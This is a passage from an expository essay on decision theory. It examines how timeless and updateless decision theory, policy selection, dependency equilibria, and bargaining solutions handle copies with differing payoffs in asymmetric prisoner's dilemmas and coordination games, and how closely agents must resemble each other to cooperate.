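Renaming actions can also change whether a game appears to have one payoff table or two. In Schwarz's puzzle, each copy gets 0 if both play action 1, 1 if both play action 2, and 2 if they differ. Suppose we swap the names of Bob's actions.

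| | Bob plays new 1 | Bob plays new 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2; 2 | 0; 0 |
| Alice plays 2 | 1; 1 | 2; 2 |

The consequences are the same as before, but Alice and Bob now have different payoff tables. A player who plays 1 against the other's 2 gets nothing as Alice and 1 as Bob. If the copies' answers match under the new names, they get 2 each whichever action they pick. Under the old names, matching answers gave them at most 1 each.

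In the evening out, Alice and Bob have different payoff tables if we describe the actions by place. The game becomes symmetric if we instead call the actions "go to my favourite" and "go to your favourite". If both players go to their own favourite, or both go to the other's, they miss each other and both get 0. If one goes to their own favourite and the other gives way, they meet, and the player who gave way gets 1 while the other gets 2. In the notation for symmetric games, a = d = 0, b = 2 and c = 1.

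Copies who receive only this description have identical inputs. Without a random device, they always go to different places. If they can randomize independently, a follower of TDT goes to her own favourite with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 3/4. A causal decision theorist who deliberates until the two actions are equally good goes to her own favourite with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. The right description depends on what the sheets of instructions contain. If they mention the two places and each player's preference between them, the inputs differ, and Alice can no longer use the symmetric version to predict what Bob will do.

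No renaming could make the skewed dilemma symmetric. Alice has a dominant action and Bob does not, whatever anyone calls their options.

### Choosing a rule for both seats

The original version of updateless decision theory, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had the same difficulty with differing inputs. Its agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. This choice does not directly determine the agent's output on any other input, so any connection between the two outputs has to come from an unspecified "mathematical intuition".

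In February 2010, Wei Dai found an example in which this method seems to fail. Someone copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. This is the anti-correlation game with numbers that distinguish the copies.

Suppose you are copy 1. If you think that your choosing A would mean that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry your choosing B would mean that it chooses B, and both options look worthless. If you think that your choosing A would mean that copy 2 chooses B, and that your choosing B would mean that it chooses A, then both options look worth $10. Either way, the options tie, so you might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so you both get nothing. Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault, though he didn't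 feel he understood the theory well enough to be sure.

His remedy was policy selection, in which the agent chooses a whole rule before it takes its actual input into account. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, expresses this as a formula. In slightly different notation, the agent first finds

f* = argmax<sub>f</sub> Σ<sub>E</sub> M(f, E) U(E)

Here f is a rule from inputs to outputs, E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the value of E. Given input X, the agent returns f*(X).

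Dai's example has four rules. Two of them assign the same letter to both numbers and earn nothing. The other two, "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2", each earn $10. The agent breaks the tie between them before it takes its number into account, so both copies pick the same rule and choose different letters.

Using the original method, both copies would choose correctly if copy 1 believed that A would lead to success and B to failure, and copy 2 believed the opposite. But those beliefs already contain the solution, and a defender of the method who appeals to them would have to explain how the two copies came to hold them.

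Policy selection also solves the evening-out game. The rules "both go to the jazz club" and "both go to the opera" each give the players an average of 1.5, while the rules that send them to different places give them nothing. If the copies break the tie in the same way, they meet. Once each knows which rule they are following, neither would want to depart from it. If the rule sends both to the jazz club, for example, Bob would prefer that they both go to the opera, but he would get nothing by going there alone.

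### Should a selfish Alice follow the rule?

In the skewed dilemma, the four rules give the following results.

| Rule | Alice gets | Bob gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in either seat | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Cooperate as Alice, defect as Bob | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Defect as Alice, cooperate as Bob | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Defect in either seat | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Cooperating in either seat gives the highest average payoff, just as it was the best action for copies who didn't know their seats. But Alice then gets 2, less than the 4 she gets under CDT.

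McAllister's formula uses a single function, U, to value each history. That suits Dai's example, because his copies always receive the same amount. Alice and Bob want different things, so anyone applying the formula to them has to decide how much each player's payoff counts. One option is to average the two payoffs, but it is unclear why Alice should care about the average.

Let w be the weight on Alice's payoff and 1 − w the weight on Bob's. We can think of w as the agent's chance of being Alice. Cooperating in both seats is worth 18 − 16w, and defecting only as Alice is worth 12w. The other two rules are never best. The agent should therefore cooperate in both seats if w is below 9/14, or about 0.64, and defect only as Alice if w is above it.

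A selfish Alice who knows her seat would set w at 1 and choose the rule under which she defects and Bob cooperates. A selfish Bob would set w at 0 and choose the rule under which both cooperate. If each follows their chosen rule, Alice defects and Bob cooperates, so he gets nothing. The same problem arose when they assumed matching moves. Choosing whole rules helps only if both copies rank the rules the same way.

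The usual argument for equal weights is that Alice should do what she would have committed to before she learned her seat. Soares and Fallenstein take this view of policy selection in general. They argue that agents who select policies outperform agents who pick the best action given what they have observed, whenever the two methods give different advice. In the skewed dilemma, this is true of an agent's average result across the two seats, but not of Alice's own result.

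In the ordinary twin dilemma, the prospect of mutual defection keeps a follower of TDT from defecting, but it does not deter Alice here. Even if Bob foresees her defection, she gets 4 rather than 2. She would prefer that both copies abandon the rule.

Alice's position resembles another problem on Yudkowsky's list of those he could not solve. A being that never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being gives you $1,000,000, provided it has predicted that you would have paid it $1,000 had the coin landed heads. The coin lands heads, and the being asks for the $1,000. Yudkowsky thought the only reflectively consistent answer was to pay, because an agent that expected to meet such problems would change itself into one that pays. But he had no general theory that gave this answer, since by then the agent knows that it will not receive the million. Under TDT's rule, Alice must likewise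 take into account everything she knows, including her seat. An agent that uses functional decision theory to select policies might pay, and might also cooperate as Alice. The two theories could therefore recommend different actions here, although they agree in symmetric games.

Even someone who would pay the $1,000 could refuse to cooperate as Alice. The million would have gone to the person who now has to pay, but the 18 goes to Bob, whom Alice does not care about.

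The argument for complying is more convincing if there really was a time when the agent didn't know its seat. Suppose a single agent knows that someone will copy it and toss a coin to assign the seats. Committing to cooperate in either seat is then worth 10 to it and committing to defect only 4, so even a causal decision theorist would commit to cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent about to face its own copy in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would change its own program to cooperate. The same reasoning applies here, and after the change Alice would no longer be free to choose again.

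If the agent made no such change, or if Alice has always been Alice, the equal chance is only hypothetical. Some people would still use it, because an agent could just as easily have faced a game skewed in its favour, where it would want its opponent to give way. But meeting one game skewed against her gives Alice no evidence that other games are skewed in her favour. A selfish agent would want a reason to believe in such games before giving up 2 units of utility on account of them.

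In Dai's example, considering how the outputs of different runs are related wasn't enough to produce a good result, even when the copies wanted the same thing. He therefore thought it might be impossible to derive a good and fair outcome this way for agents with different programs and preferences, and suggested that they might need an explicit method for merging their preferences.

Alice and Bob can both gain from such a method. Suppose they have independent coins and adopt a rule on which Alice cooperates 45% of the time and Bob 70% of the time. Alice can then expect about 5.9 and Bob about 8, and both amounts are more than the 4 each would get from mutual defection. Alice could still expect 9.6 by defecting for certain if Bob kept to the rule. But if her reasons for defecting would lead him to defect as well, she would get 4 and, this time, be worse off for defecting. Many other rules also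 give both players more than 4, but Alice and Bob rank them differently, so they would need a way to choose one.

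## Which outcome should copies with different payoffs settle on?

Alice and Bob may both see that they could do better than mutual defection and still disagree about what to do instead. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In a symmetric game, copies who must match don't disagree about efficiency, because they rank the matching outcomes in the same order. In the skewed dilemma, three of the four outcomes are efficient: mutual cooperation (2 for Alice, 18 for Bob), Alice defecting alone (12 and 0), and mutual defection (4 and 4).

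Independent coins make mutual defection inefficient, but they also add many new outcomes to disagree about. Suppose Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates with probability x. Her expected payoff is then 12 − 10x and his is 18x, so both get more than 4 whenever x is between 2/9 and 4/5. Within that range, Alice prefers a lower x and Bob prefers a higher one.

This conflict remains even though both copies run the same computation. Each copy can work out the whole range and knows that the other has done so, but the best option in that range is different for each copy. The procedure therefore needs a further rule before it can return one value of x for both.

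### Enforcing a division and choosing one

Participants in the LessWrong discussions of TDT distinguished two problems: how to get selfish players to keep to a division when each could gain by departing from it, and which division they should keep to. A way to make players keep to a division doesn't determine which division they should choose.

Suppose two copies each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each copy gets what it named, and otherwise both get nothing. Copies with identical inputs and no random device must name the same number, so they do best with 5. If one is told "you are Alice" and the other "you are Bob", they could also follow the rule "9 as Alice, 1 as Bob". Policy selection that averages Alice's and Bob's payoffs ranks these rules equally, since any division of the full $10 gives an average of $5.

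Other means of enforcement also leave open which outcome to choose. Fourny describes Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium", in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which in the skewed dilemma means at least 4 each. Kalai and Kalai (2011) similarly point out in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that games in which players can commit themselves by contract have large sets of Nash equilibria, so game theorists still have to recommend one.

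### Removing outcomes that a player could avoid

Fourny's own proposal, the perfectly transparent equilibrium, extends Hofstadter's superrationality to players with different payoffs. It assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that both things would still be true if either player had chosen differently. The players choose single actions, and neither is ever indifferent between two outcomes. The method has three steps:

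1. Find the worst payoff that each action could give its player. The highest of these is the amount the player can guarantee.
2. Remove every outcome that gives either player less than their guaranteed amount.
3. Recalculate the guarantees from the outcomes that remain, ignoring any action that has none left, and repeat.

In the twin dilemma, each player can guarantee $1,000 by defecting. This removes the two outcomes in which a lone cooperator gets nothing. The only remaining outcome in which Alice cooperates is mutual cooperation, so cooperating now guarantees her $1,000,000, and likewise for Bob. The second round therefore removes mutual defection. The argument doesn't rely on symmetry, so Fourny can apply it to other games.

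In the skewed dilemma, both players can guarantee 4 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives Alice only 2, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The first round therefore eliminates these three outcomes, leaving only mutual defection. Fourny proves that an equilibrium of this kind is always unique, and efficient among the outcomes players can reach without randomizing. Mutual defection is efficient in this sense, but players who randomize could improve on it.

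The method can also find cooperation between players whose payoffs differ. One of Fourny's examples gives each player three actions.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays D | 6; 8 | 1; 2 | 4; 4 |
| Row plays E | 3; 1 | 0; 7 | 2; 3 |
| Row plays F | 7; 0 | 8; 5 | 5; 6 |

F is dominant for the row player, and the only Nash equilibrium gives the row player 5 and the column player 6. Fourny's method instead eliminates outcomes that give either player less than they can guarantee themselves. The row player can guarantee 5 and the column player 3, which leaves (6; 8), (8; 5) and (5; 6). Among these, the guarantees rise to 6 and 8, so only (6; 8) survives. Both players do better there than at the Nash equilibrium, though the row player gives up F.

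Some games have no such equilibrium. In Chicken, each driver can guarantee at least 1 by giving way, so the crash is eliminated first. Going straight then guarantees each driver 5, but no outcome gives both drivers 5, so the remaining outcomes are eliminated too. The evening-out game also has no such equilibrium once its ties are broken. Fourny tested 12 million games with three actions each, and about 9 million had an equilibrium of this kind.

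Fourny's method does not agree with TDT in every symmetric game. In Chicken, under TDT, copies who must make the same choice should give way, but Fourny's method gives no answer. When it does give an answer in a symmetric game, that answer is the superrational one. However, the method assumes that players predict each other correctly in every hypothetical case, whereas the argument for copies assumes that they run the same computation.

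The skewed dilemma doesn't require such a strong assumption. Fourny describes a weaker method, from Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, that removes an action only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some other action. Repeating this leaves only mutual defection, by the same argument that TDT copies used when they knew their seats and chose single actions.

### Dependency equilibrium

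The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn drops the assumption that the other player's probabilities stay fixed. He wanted to show how cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could be rational. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) dates the idea to 24 years earlier, about when Hofstadter proposed superrationality.

Take a joint probability distribution p over pairs of actions. If Alice takes action i, her conditional expected payoff is

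Σ<sub>j</sub> p(Bob plays j | Alice plays i) × u(i, j)

where u(i, j) is her payoff when she plays i and Bob plays j. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, keep the usual assumption that neither choice causes the other, but allow the players to believe that the choices are correlated.

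As in evidential decision theory, an action with zero probability is a problem because the formula would divide by zero. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that Spohn's definition avoids this by taking a limit. To test mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, we give mutual defection a tiny probability and each mismatch a far smaller one, then let all three probabilities shrink to zero. A player who considers defecting then expects the other to defect too, so cooperating is better. If we instead assume that a player who cooperates will almost certainly do so alone, mutual defection also meets the definition.

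There are many equilibria between these two. Take the dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let q be each player's overall probability of cooperating. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability (1 + q)/2 if Alice does, and q/2 if she defects, and that the same is true of Alice given Bob's move. Cooperating is then worth

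2 × (1 + q)/2 = 1 + q

and defecting is worth

3 × q/2 + 1 × (1 − q/2) = 1 + q.

Both players are indifferent between their actions for every value of q, so this game has equilibria worth every amount from 1 to 2. Having so many equilibria is not unusual. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) gives a formula for the size of these sets, and with two players and two actions each, the equations for a typical game define a curve. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) notes that a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria.

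Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, picks out mutual cooperation as the efficient equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Choosing the efficient equilibrium is an extra principle. Exact copies in a symmetric game don't need it, because they know their moves will match, which leaves mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium. Copies with different payoffs have no guarantee that their moves will match, so they may need such a principle.

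In the skewed dilemma, Alice's reason for defecting holds no matter how the two moves are correlated, so mutual defection is the only dependency equilibrium if the players must choose single actions.

The result changes if a probability of cooperating counts as an action. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents in distant parts of the universe who reason alike but have different goals and cannot communicate. He lets them choose probabilities over their options, and proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for the players is a dependency equilibrium.

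For example, x = 0.7 gives Alice 5 and Bob 12.6. Suppose each believes that the other will follow this plan if they follow it themselves, and will otherwise defect for certain. Each can then get at most 4 by departing from the plan, so both keep to it. But beliefs of the same kind would also support x = 0.3, which gives Alice 9 and Bob 5.4. These beliefs work like threats, although nobody has made one, and TDT offers no reason to hold one set of them rather than another.

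### Dividing the gains by bargaining

Treutlein argues that agents in this position could settle on the Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. It is different from a Nash equilibrium. Treutlein argues that the bargaining solution's axioms are plausible enough to make it a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

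Take mutual defection, worth 4 to each, as the disagreement point. With Bob always cooperating, the product of the gains is

(12 − 10x − 4)(18x − 4) = −180x² + 184x − 32

This is highest at x = 184/360, or about 0.511. Alice's expected payoff is then about 6.9 and Bob's about 9.2, both higher than under the rule where Alice cooperates 45% of the time and Bob 70%. They don't need a shared random signal, because only Alice randomises and she can do so privately.

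Bob has no reason to break this deal even if he reasons causally. He prefers to cooperate whenever Alice's probability of cooperating is above 2/5, and here it is 0.511. Only Alice is tempted to defect, since she would get 12 if Bob still cooperated. The deal therefore depends on her believing that he would defect if she did.

The solution doesn't depend on the units we use to measure each player's utility. If we multiply Alice's payoffs by ten, the product of the gains also becomes ten times as large, so the best x stays the same. The copies need this property if each player's utility scale is arbitrary.

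Other bargaining rules can divide the gains differently. The "egalitarian" rule, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, maximises the smaller of the two gains. In this game the gains are then equal, at x = 3/7, and each player can expect about 7.7. Unlike Nash's rule, it requires a way to compare a unit of Alice's utility with a unit of Bob's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. It gives the same result as Nash's rule in this game, because the efficient outcomes that give both players at least 4 lie on a straight line and both rules select its midpoint.

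The disagreement point is harder to justify, because Alice and Bob never negotiate and so have no talks that could break down. Treutlein treats this as an open problem and considers two candidates, a Nash equilibrium of the original game and the threat point from Nash's later theory, in which each player chooses a threat to improve their bargaining position. In the skewed dilemma, both are mutual defection. Defecting raises Alice's payoff and lowers Bob's whatever Bob does, and once she threatens to defect, defecting also raises his payoff and lowers hers. Treutlein shows that in other games, bargaining from the threat point can leave a player worse off than at a Nash equilibrium.

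Treutlein also objects to simply putting the players' utilities on a common scale and maximising the sum, because some players might do worse than they would with no compromise. Policy selection with equal weights has this fault in the skewed dilemma, where it leaves Alice with 2. Weighting her payoff by 9/14 and Bob's by 5/14 removes the fault but doesn't choose an outcome, because every value of x then gives the same weighted total.

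### Letting Bob pay Alice

If Bob could pay Alice for cooperating, both could do better than under any of these plans. Mutual cooperation yields 20 in total, and any payment from Bob between 2 and 14 would leave both players with more than 4.

Kalai and Kalai propose a particular payment. Their cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, splits any game between two players into a team game, in which both get the same, and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A shorter paper, Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), gives the formula. If A and B are the tables of Alice's and Bob's payoffs, then

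(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

| Alice's action | Bob's action | Team game: each gets | Zero-sum game: Alice; Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 10 | −8; 8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 6 | −6; 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | 6; −6 |
| Defect | Defect | 4 | 0; 0 |

The best result in the team game is 10 each. In the zero-sum game, both players do best by defecting, which gives each 0. Adding the two results gives 10 each. To reach it, the players cooperate, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 18, and Bob then pays Alice 8. They never play the zero-sum game, which is only used to measure how well each could do at the other's expense.

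The team game contains the same averages as policy selection with equal weight on each seat, so both methods recommend mutual cooperation. The coco value adds compensation for Alice. Kalai and Kalai show that it is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. The total must be as large as possible, a player who gets more than the other in every cell must have the higher value, and a player must never lose by having an extra action. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to their value, and adding an action equivalent to a mixture of existing ones must change nothing. None of these axioms depends on how the players reason, so they apply equally to strangers and copies.

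The solution needs a currency that both players value equally, a way to transfer it, and a binding agreement to transfer it. A one-shot game without later dealings has none of these, and the copies can't replace the payment with randomisation, because their payoffs total 20 only if both are certain to cooperate. The solution also depends on the units. Multiplying Alice's payoffs by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but changes the coco value to 78 for her and 42 for Bob. She should now defect while he cooperates, and pay him 42 of her 120. This makes sense if the payoffs are dollars that both players value equally, but not if each player's utility scale is arbitrary.

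### Programs that respond to each other

In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) tries to derive cooperation from causal reasoning by agents who choose programs before they play. In the simplest version, each program responds to the other player's action, and the payoffs depend on how often each outcome would occur if the programs kept responding to each other. Kosoy keeps only the equilibria that remain when a particular kind of small random error is added. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kosoy expects both players to choose a program that always answers cooperation with cooperation and very occasionally answers defection with cooperation, so once both programs cooperate, they continue to do so.

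Kosoy offered this as a belief and left open whether the equilibria are efficient in general. When Stuart Armstrong asked about prisoner's dilemmas with unequal payoffs, Kosoy replied that the sizes of the payoffs matter, and that these forgiving programs fail if the payoff for mutual cooperation is below the average of the two mismatch payoffs. Under the same condition, copies with independent coins should randomise under TDT. In the skewed dilemma, the condition holds for Alice, whose mismatch payoffs average 6, but not for Bob.

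Kosoy's post doesn't solve a game of that kind, but we can rule out an outcome in which both players are certain to cooperate. Either player can secure at least 4 by choosing a program that always defects, and mutual cooperation would give Alice only 2.

### What TDT contributes

| Proposal | Alice; Bob in the skewed dilemma | What it adds to TDT |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly transparent equilibrium | 4; 4 | Correct prediction in every hypothetical case |
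| Dependency equilibrium, single actions | 4; 4 | Nothing that affects this game |
| Dependency equilibrium, with coins | Many, including 5; 12.6 and 9; 5.4 | Beliefs about how the other's choice varies with one's own |
| Nash bargaining | 6.9; 9.2 | A disagreement point and a rule for dividing gains |
| Coco value | 10; 10 | Payments, a common currency and a rule for dividing gains |
| Kosoy's proposal | At least 4 each, otherwise unknown | A choice of programs and a test of stability |

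Without a further principle, the only outcome that follows from TDT is mutual defection, and only if the copies know their seats and cannot randomise. If Alice can randomise, her argument for defecting rules out only probabilities of cooperation above 4/5. Cooperating with probability 0.511 might get her 6.9, whereas defecting guarantees her 4.

Nash bargaining and the coco value add principles of fairness. A shared computation can help copies apply such a principle, because both can work out x = 0.511 from the full payoff table before either reads which player it is. But the shared computation doesn't give selfish copies a reason to adopt the principle. Alice prefers the egalitarian rule, which gives her 7.7 instead of 6.9, and Bob prefers Nash's, which gives him 9.2 instead of 7.7.

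If each followed the efficient plan that suited them best and still gave the other at least 4, Alice would cooperate with probability 2/9 and Bob would always cooperate. She could expect about 9.8 and he could expect exactly 4, the same as from mutual defection. He could expect about 5.8 by defecting instead, unless his defection meant that she would defect too. Each player's best choice again depends on how the other's choice depends on it, which is the regress that Yudkowsky could not resolve.

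## How exact must the copy be?

Even copies are not quite identical if their payoffs differ, because one reads "you are Alice" and the other "you are Bob". Most similar agents would also differ in their memories, surroundings and computing power. If any such difference broke the connection between their choices, TDT's case for cooperating would apply to almost no game anyone is likely to play.

### Four ways of being alike

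| What the players share | Example | Does it support TDT's argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Their whole physical state and surroundings | Duplicates in duplicate rooms | Yes, but the argument needs less |
| A program, but not its inputs | One program in two different seats | Only if the difference in inputs doesn't affect the answer |
| The procedure that settles this decision | People with different memories who would reason about the game in the same way | Yes |
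| A tendency to choose alike | Siblings who made the same choice in nine of their last ten games | Only if the tendency comes from a shared computation |

TDT's argument requires both moves to depend on the output of one computation. A perfect duplicate of you in a duplicate room would do everything you did, including copying any drawing you made. As *notes on can you control the past* points out, it is much easier to find someone who would draw something else but make the same choice in one limited decision. Cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only a second instance of your decision algorithm, which is much smaller than your whole mind.

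The two players don't have to reach their choices by the same steps. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician Gauss, who as a schoolboy had to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5,050, and a pupil who did every addition correctly would have reached the same number. If we can prove that two computations always return the same answer, Yudkowsky lets us represent both with a single node.

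In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the real agent, Andy, sits in a green room, and the predictor simulates him in a blue one. The inputs differ, so strictly speaking the two Andys run different computations. But the colour has nothing to do with Andy's reasons for taking one box or two, so Yudkowsky expects both Andys to reach the same conclusion, although he doesn't claim to prove it. If the predictor simulated a million Andys in rooms of every colour except green, and 999 in every 1,000 took only one box, it could be 99.9% confident that the real Andy would too.

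The same reasoning should apply to Alice and Bob if their rooms have different wallpaper, unless the difference matters to them. Yudkowsky accepts that an Andy who knew the real Andy had green walls might choose differently in a green room. In the skewed dilemma, Alice needs to know that she is Alice to know which payoffs are hers. In a symmetric game, the names are as irrelevant as the wallpaper, because each player faces the same question once we replace "Alice" or "Bob" with "I".

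### Two thresholds in the twin dilemma

Suppose Alice doesn't know whether Bob runs her computation. Let m be the probability that he does. Otherwise he chooses independently and cooperates with probability s. Yudkowsky represents uncertainty of this kind with a "gating variable", an extra node that determines which computation the other party runs. In the twin dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000, a follower of TDT calculates:

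- Cooperate: $1,000,000m + $1,000,000(1 − m)s
- Defect: $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − m)s

The terms containing s are the same, so Alice doesn't need to know how an independent Bob would behave. She cooperates if $1,000,000m is more than $1,000, or m is above 0.001.

Now suppose all she knows is that Bob will match her move with probability r, whichever move she makes. Her conditional expected payoffs are:

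- Cooperate: $1,000,000r
- Defect: $1,000r + $1,001,000(1 − r) = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r

Cooperating is better if r is above 0.5005.

The thresholds look very different because r includes coincidences and m does not. If Bob just tosses a fair coin, he matches Alice half the time without any connection between them. If he runs her computation with probability m and otherwise tosses a fair coin, he matches her with probability m + (1 − m)/2. When m is 0.001, this is 0.5005.

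Both calculations depend on how much more likely Bob is to cooperate if Alice cooperates than if she defects. This gap is m in the first calculation and 2r − 1 in the second. Bob's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to Alice and her own defection is worth $1,000, so she should cooperate if the gap is more than one in a thousand.

An evidential decision theorist counts every correlation between her choice and Bob's, whereas a follower of TDT counts only what depends on the output of her computation. Suppose Bob runs Alice's computation on faulty hardware that reverses the answer 10% of the time, so he cooperates with probability 0.9 if the computation outputs "cooperate" and 0.1 if it outputs "defect". *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a similar example with three calculators, two showing 56,088 and the third 56,086. We would still treat all three as performing the same calculation,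 and allow for a random fault. Alice, following TDT, therefore counts the whole gap between 0.9 and 0.1, and cooperates.

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob match 90% of the time because something in the local water affects how inclined people are to cooperate. Alice's computation doesn't affect the water, so under TDT she should ignore this correlation, just as she should ignore the gene when deciding whether to chew gum. An evidential decision theorist would cooperate if her own choice were still evidence about the water.

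| What Alice knows about Bob | TDT | Conditional payoffs | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| He runs her computation with probability 0.01 and otherwise chooses independently | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| He runs her computation, but his hardware reverses 10% of answers | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| He matches her 90% of the time because of the water | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| He chooses independently | Defect | Defect | Defect |

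A causal decision theorist defects in every row, even if m or r is 1, because she assumes her choice doesn't affect Bob's chance of cooperating, however she estimated that chance.

### A 90% match

Soares and Fallenstein respond to the complaint that people seldom meet identical copies of themselves by considering an opponent whose move is guaranteed to match yours nine times out of ten and to differ the tenth time. They think it prudent to cooperate. In their version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. Cooperating therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has one of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2.

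With these payoffs, r has to be above 0.75. The match has to be closer than in the twin dilemma because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the benefit of the other player's cooperation. If defecting always gains a player 1 and the other's cooperation is always worth G, the gap has to be more than 1/G. G is 2 in Soares and Fallenstein's game and 1,000 in the twin dilemma, where the unit is $1,000.

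The guarantee matters because a record of matching moves doesn't establish a gap. If two unrelated players each defect 95% of the time, their moves match 90.5% of the time, but neither is more likely to cooperate when the other does, so all three theories recommend defecting. Even if there is a gap, a follower of TDT would want to know whether it came from a shared computation or from something like the water.

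A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a population in which half the opponents follow TDT and half follow CDT. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. A follower of TDT who can't tell the two kinds of opponent apart would average 2.5 by cooperating and get 1 by defecting, because the other followers of TDT choose as she does. She therefore cooperates, and the followers of CDT she meets defect and get 6.

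Yudkowsky replied that the size of the correlated group might matter. In this game, a group that made up less than a fifth of the opponents would do better to defect, since its members' choices would affect too few of the players they met. But if every small group reasoned this way, he added, they would all belong to one large correlated group.

### Players who approximate the theory differently

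Even if both players want to follow TDT, they may not follow it in exactly the same way. According to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, an essay published online by the end of September 2022, this difference could be enough to make them both defect. The essay is mainly about functional and updateless decision theory but extends the point to TDT.

An ideal follower of one of these theories would calculate every expected payoff exactly. Real agents have limited computing power, so they estimate payoffs from random samples or use rules of thumb. Two agents are unlikely to take precisely the same shortcuts, so the essay gives each agent's approximation its own node in the diagram. An arrow runs from the ideal theory to each approximation, but no arrow connects the two approximations.

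Alice can set only the node for the computation she actually runs. Setting it cuts the arrow from the ideal theory to that node and leaves Bob's move unchanged. She is then in the same position as a causal decision theorist, so she defects. Bob reasons the same way and defects too.

Conditional probabilities would preserve the connection between Alice's and Bob's outputs, because hers is evidence of what the ideal theory recommends and therefore of what his approximation returns. Suppose Alice initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either action, and each approximation independently gets the ideal answer 90% of the time. If Alice's approximation returns "cooperate", Bob's does so with probability (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. If hers returns "defect", the probability that his returns "cooperate" is 0.18.

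| How Alice evaluates her output | Chance Bob cooperates if she does | Chance Bob cooperates if she defects | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on her own node | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Conditional probability | 0.82 | 0.18 | $820,000 | $181,000 |

The essay's conclusion is that anyone who wants reliable cooperation between similar agents should prefer a version of these theories that uses conditional probabilities.

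That version would not support cooperation if Alice already knew that the ideal theory recommended it. She would then learn nothing more about Bob's output from her own. He would cooperate 90% of the time whatever she did, so she would do better to defect. The essay excludes this case by assuming that there is no "screening off", meaning that nothing Alice already knows makes her output uninformative about Bob's. It also concedes that agents who start from different basic principles, and refine them separately, might not be correlated enough to cooperate under either version.

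A defender of the version that uses surgery could reply that Alice and Bob might happen to use the same approximation. The essay argues that this chance is too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference would break the connection. But in the twin dilemma, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. A common standard for approximating the theory could raise the chance, although according to the essay, probably no standard would be precise enough, and an agent with more computing power probably wouldn't give up accuracy to match a weaker one.

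They might also follow the ideal theory exactly in simple games and approximate it only in harder ones. The essay argues that they would then have to agree on which games to treat as simple. It represents a decision theory, or part of one, as a table that lists an action for every situation it covers, so two tables that differ in a single row count as different computations. This seems stricter than Yudkowsky's approach. He would let us use one node for the answer two procedures give in the twin dilemma if we can prove that they give the same one, even if they differ in other games.

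Another suggestion is for each player to choose as if setting the output of the ideal theory, which has arrows to both players. According to the essay, this fails when both players do it. Each expects the other to imagine a game between two ideal players and therefore to cooperate, so each defects to take advantage of that cooperation.

A commenter objected that the essay takes the rules for drawing nodes too seriously. The commenter argued that people add such nodes to get a practical model of what happens when they make decisions, and that agents who care about different things may draw different models. Alice could then use one node for both approximations if this helped her predict Bob.

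Yudkowsky had already drawn an arrow from an agent's computation to a predictor's imperfect simulation of it, though he called his reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He justified the arrow partly by noting that if the agent's computation were different, the predictor would simulate something different. This doesn't hold for Bob, who isn't simulating Alice. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists "computations uncertainly correlated to other computations" among the things TDT could not yet represent properly. TDT has no rule for when two similar computations may share a node, so it doesn't settle whether Alice should cooperate.

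### Players who can observe how alike they are

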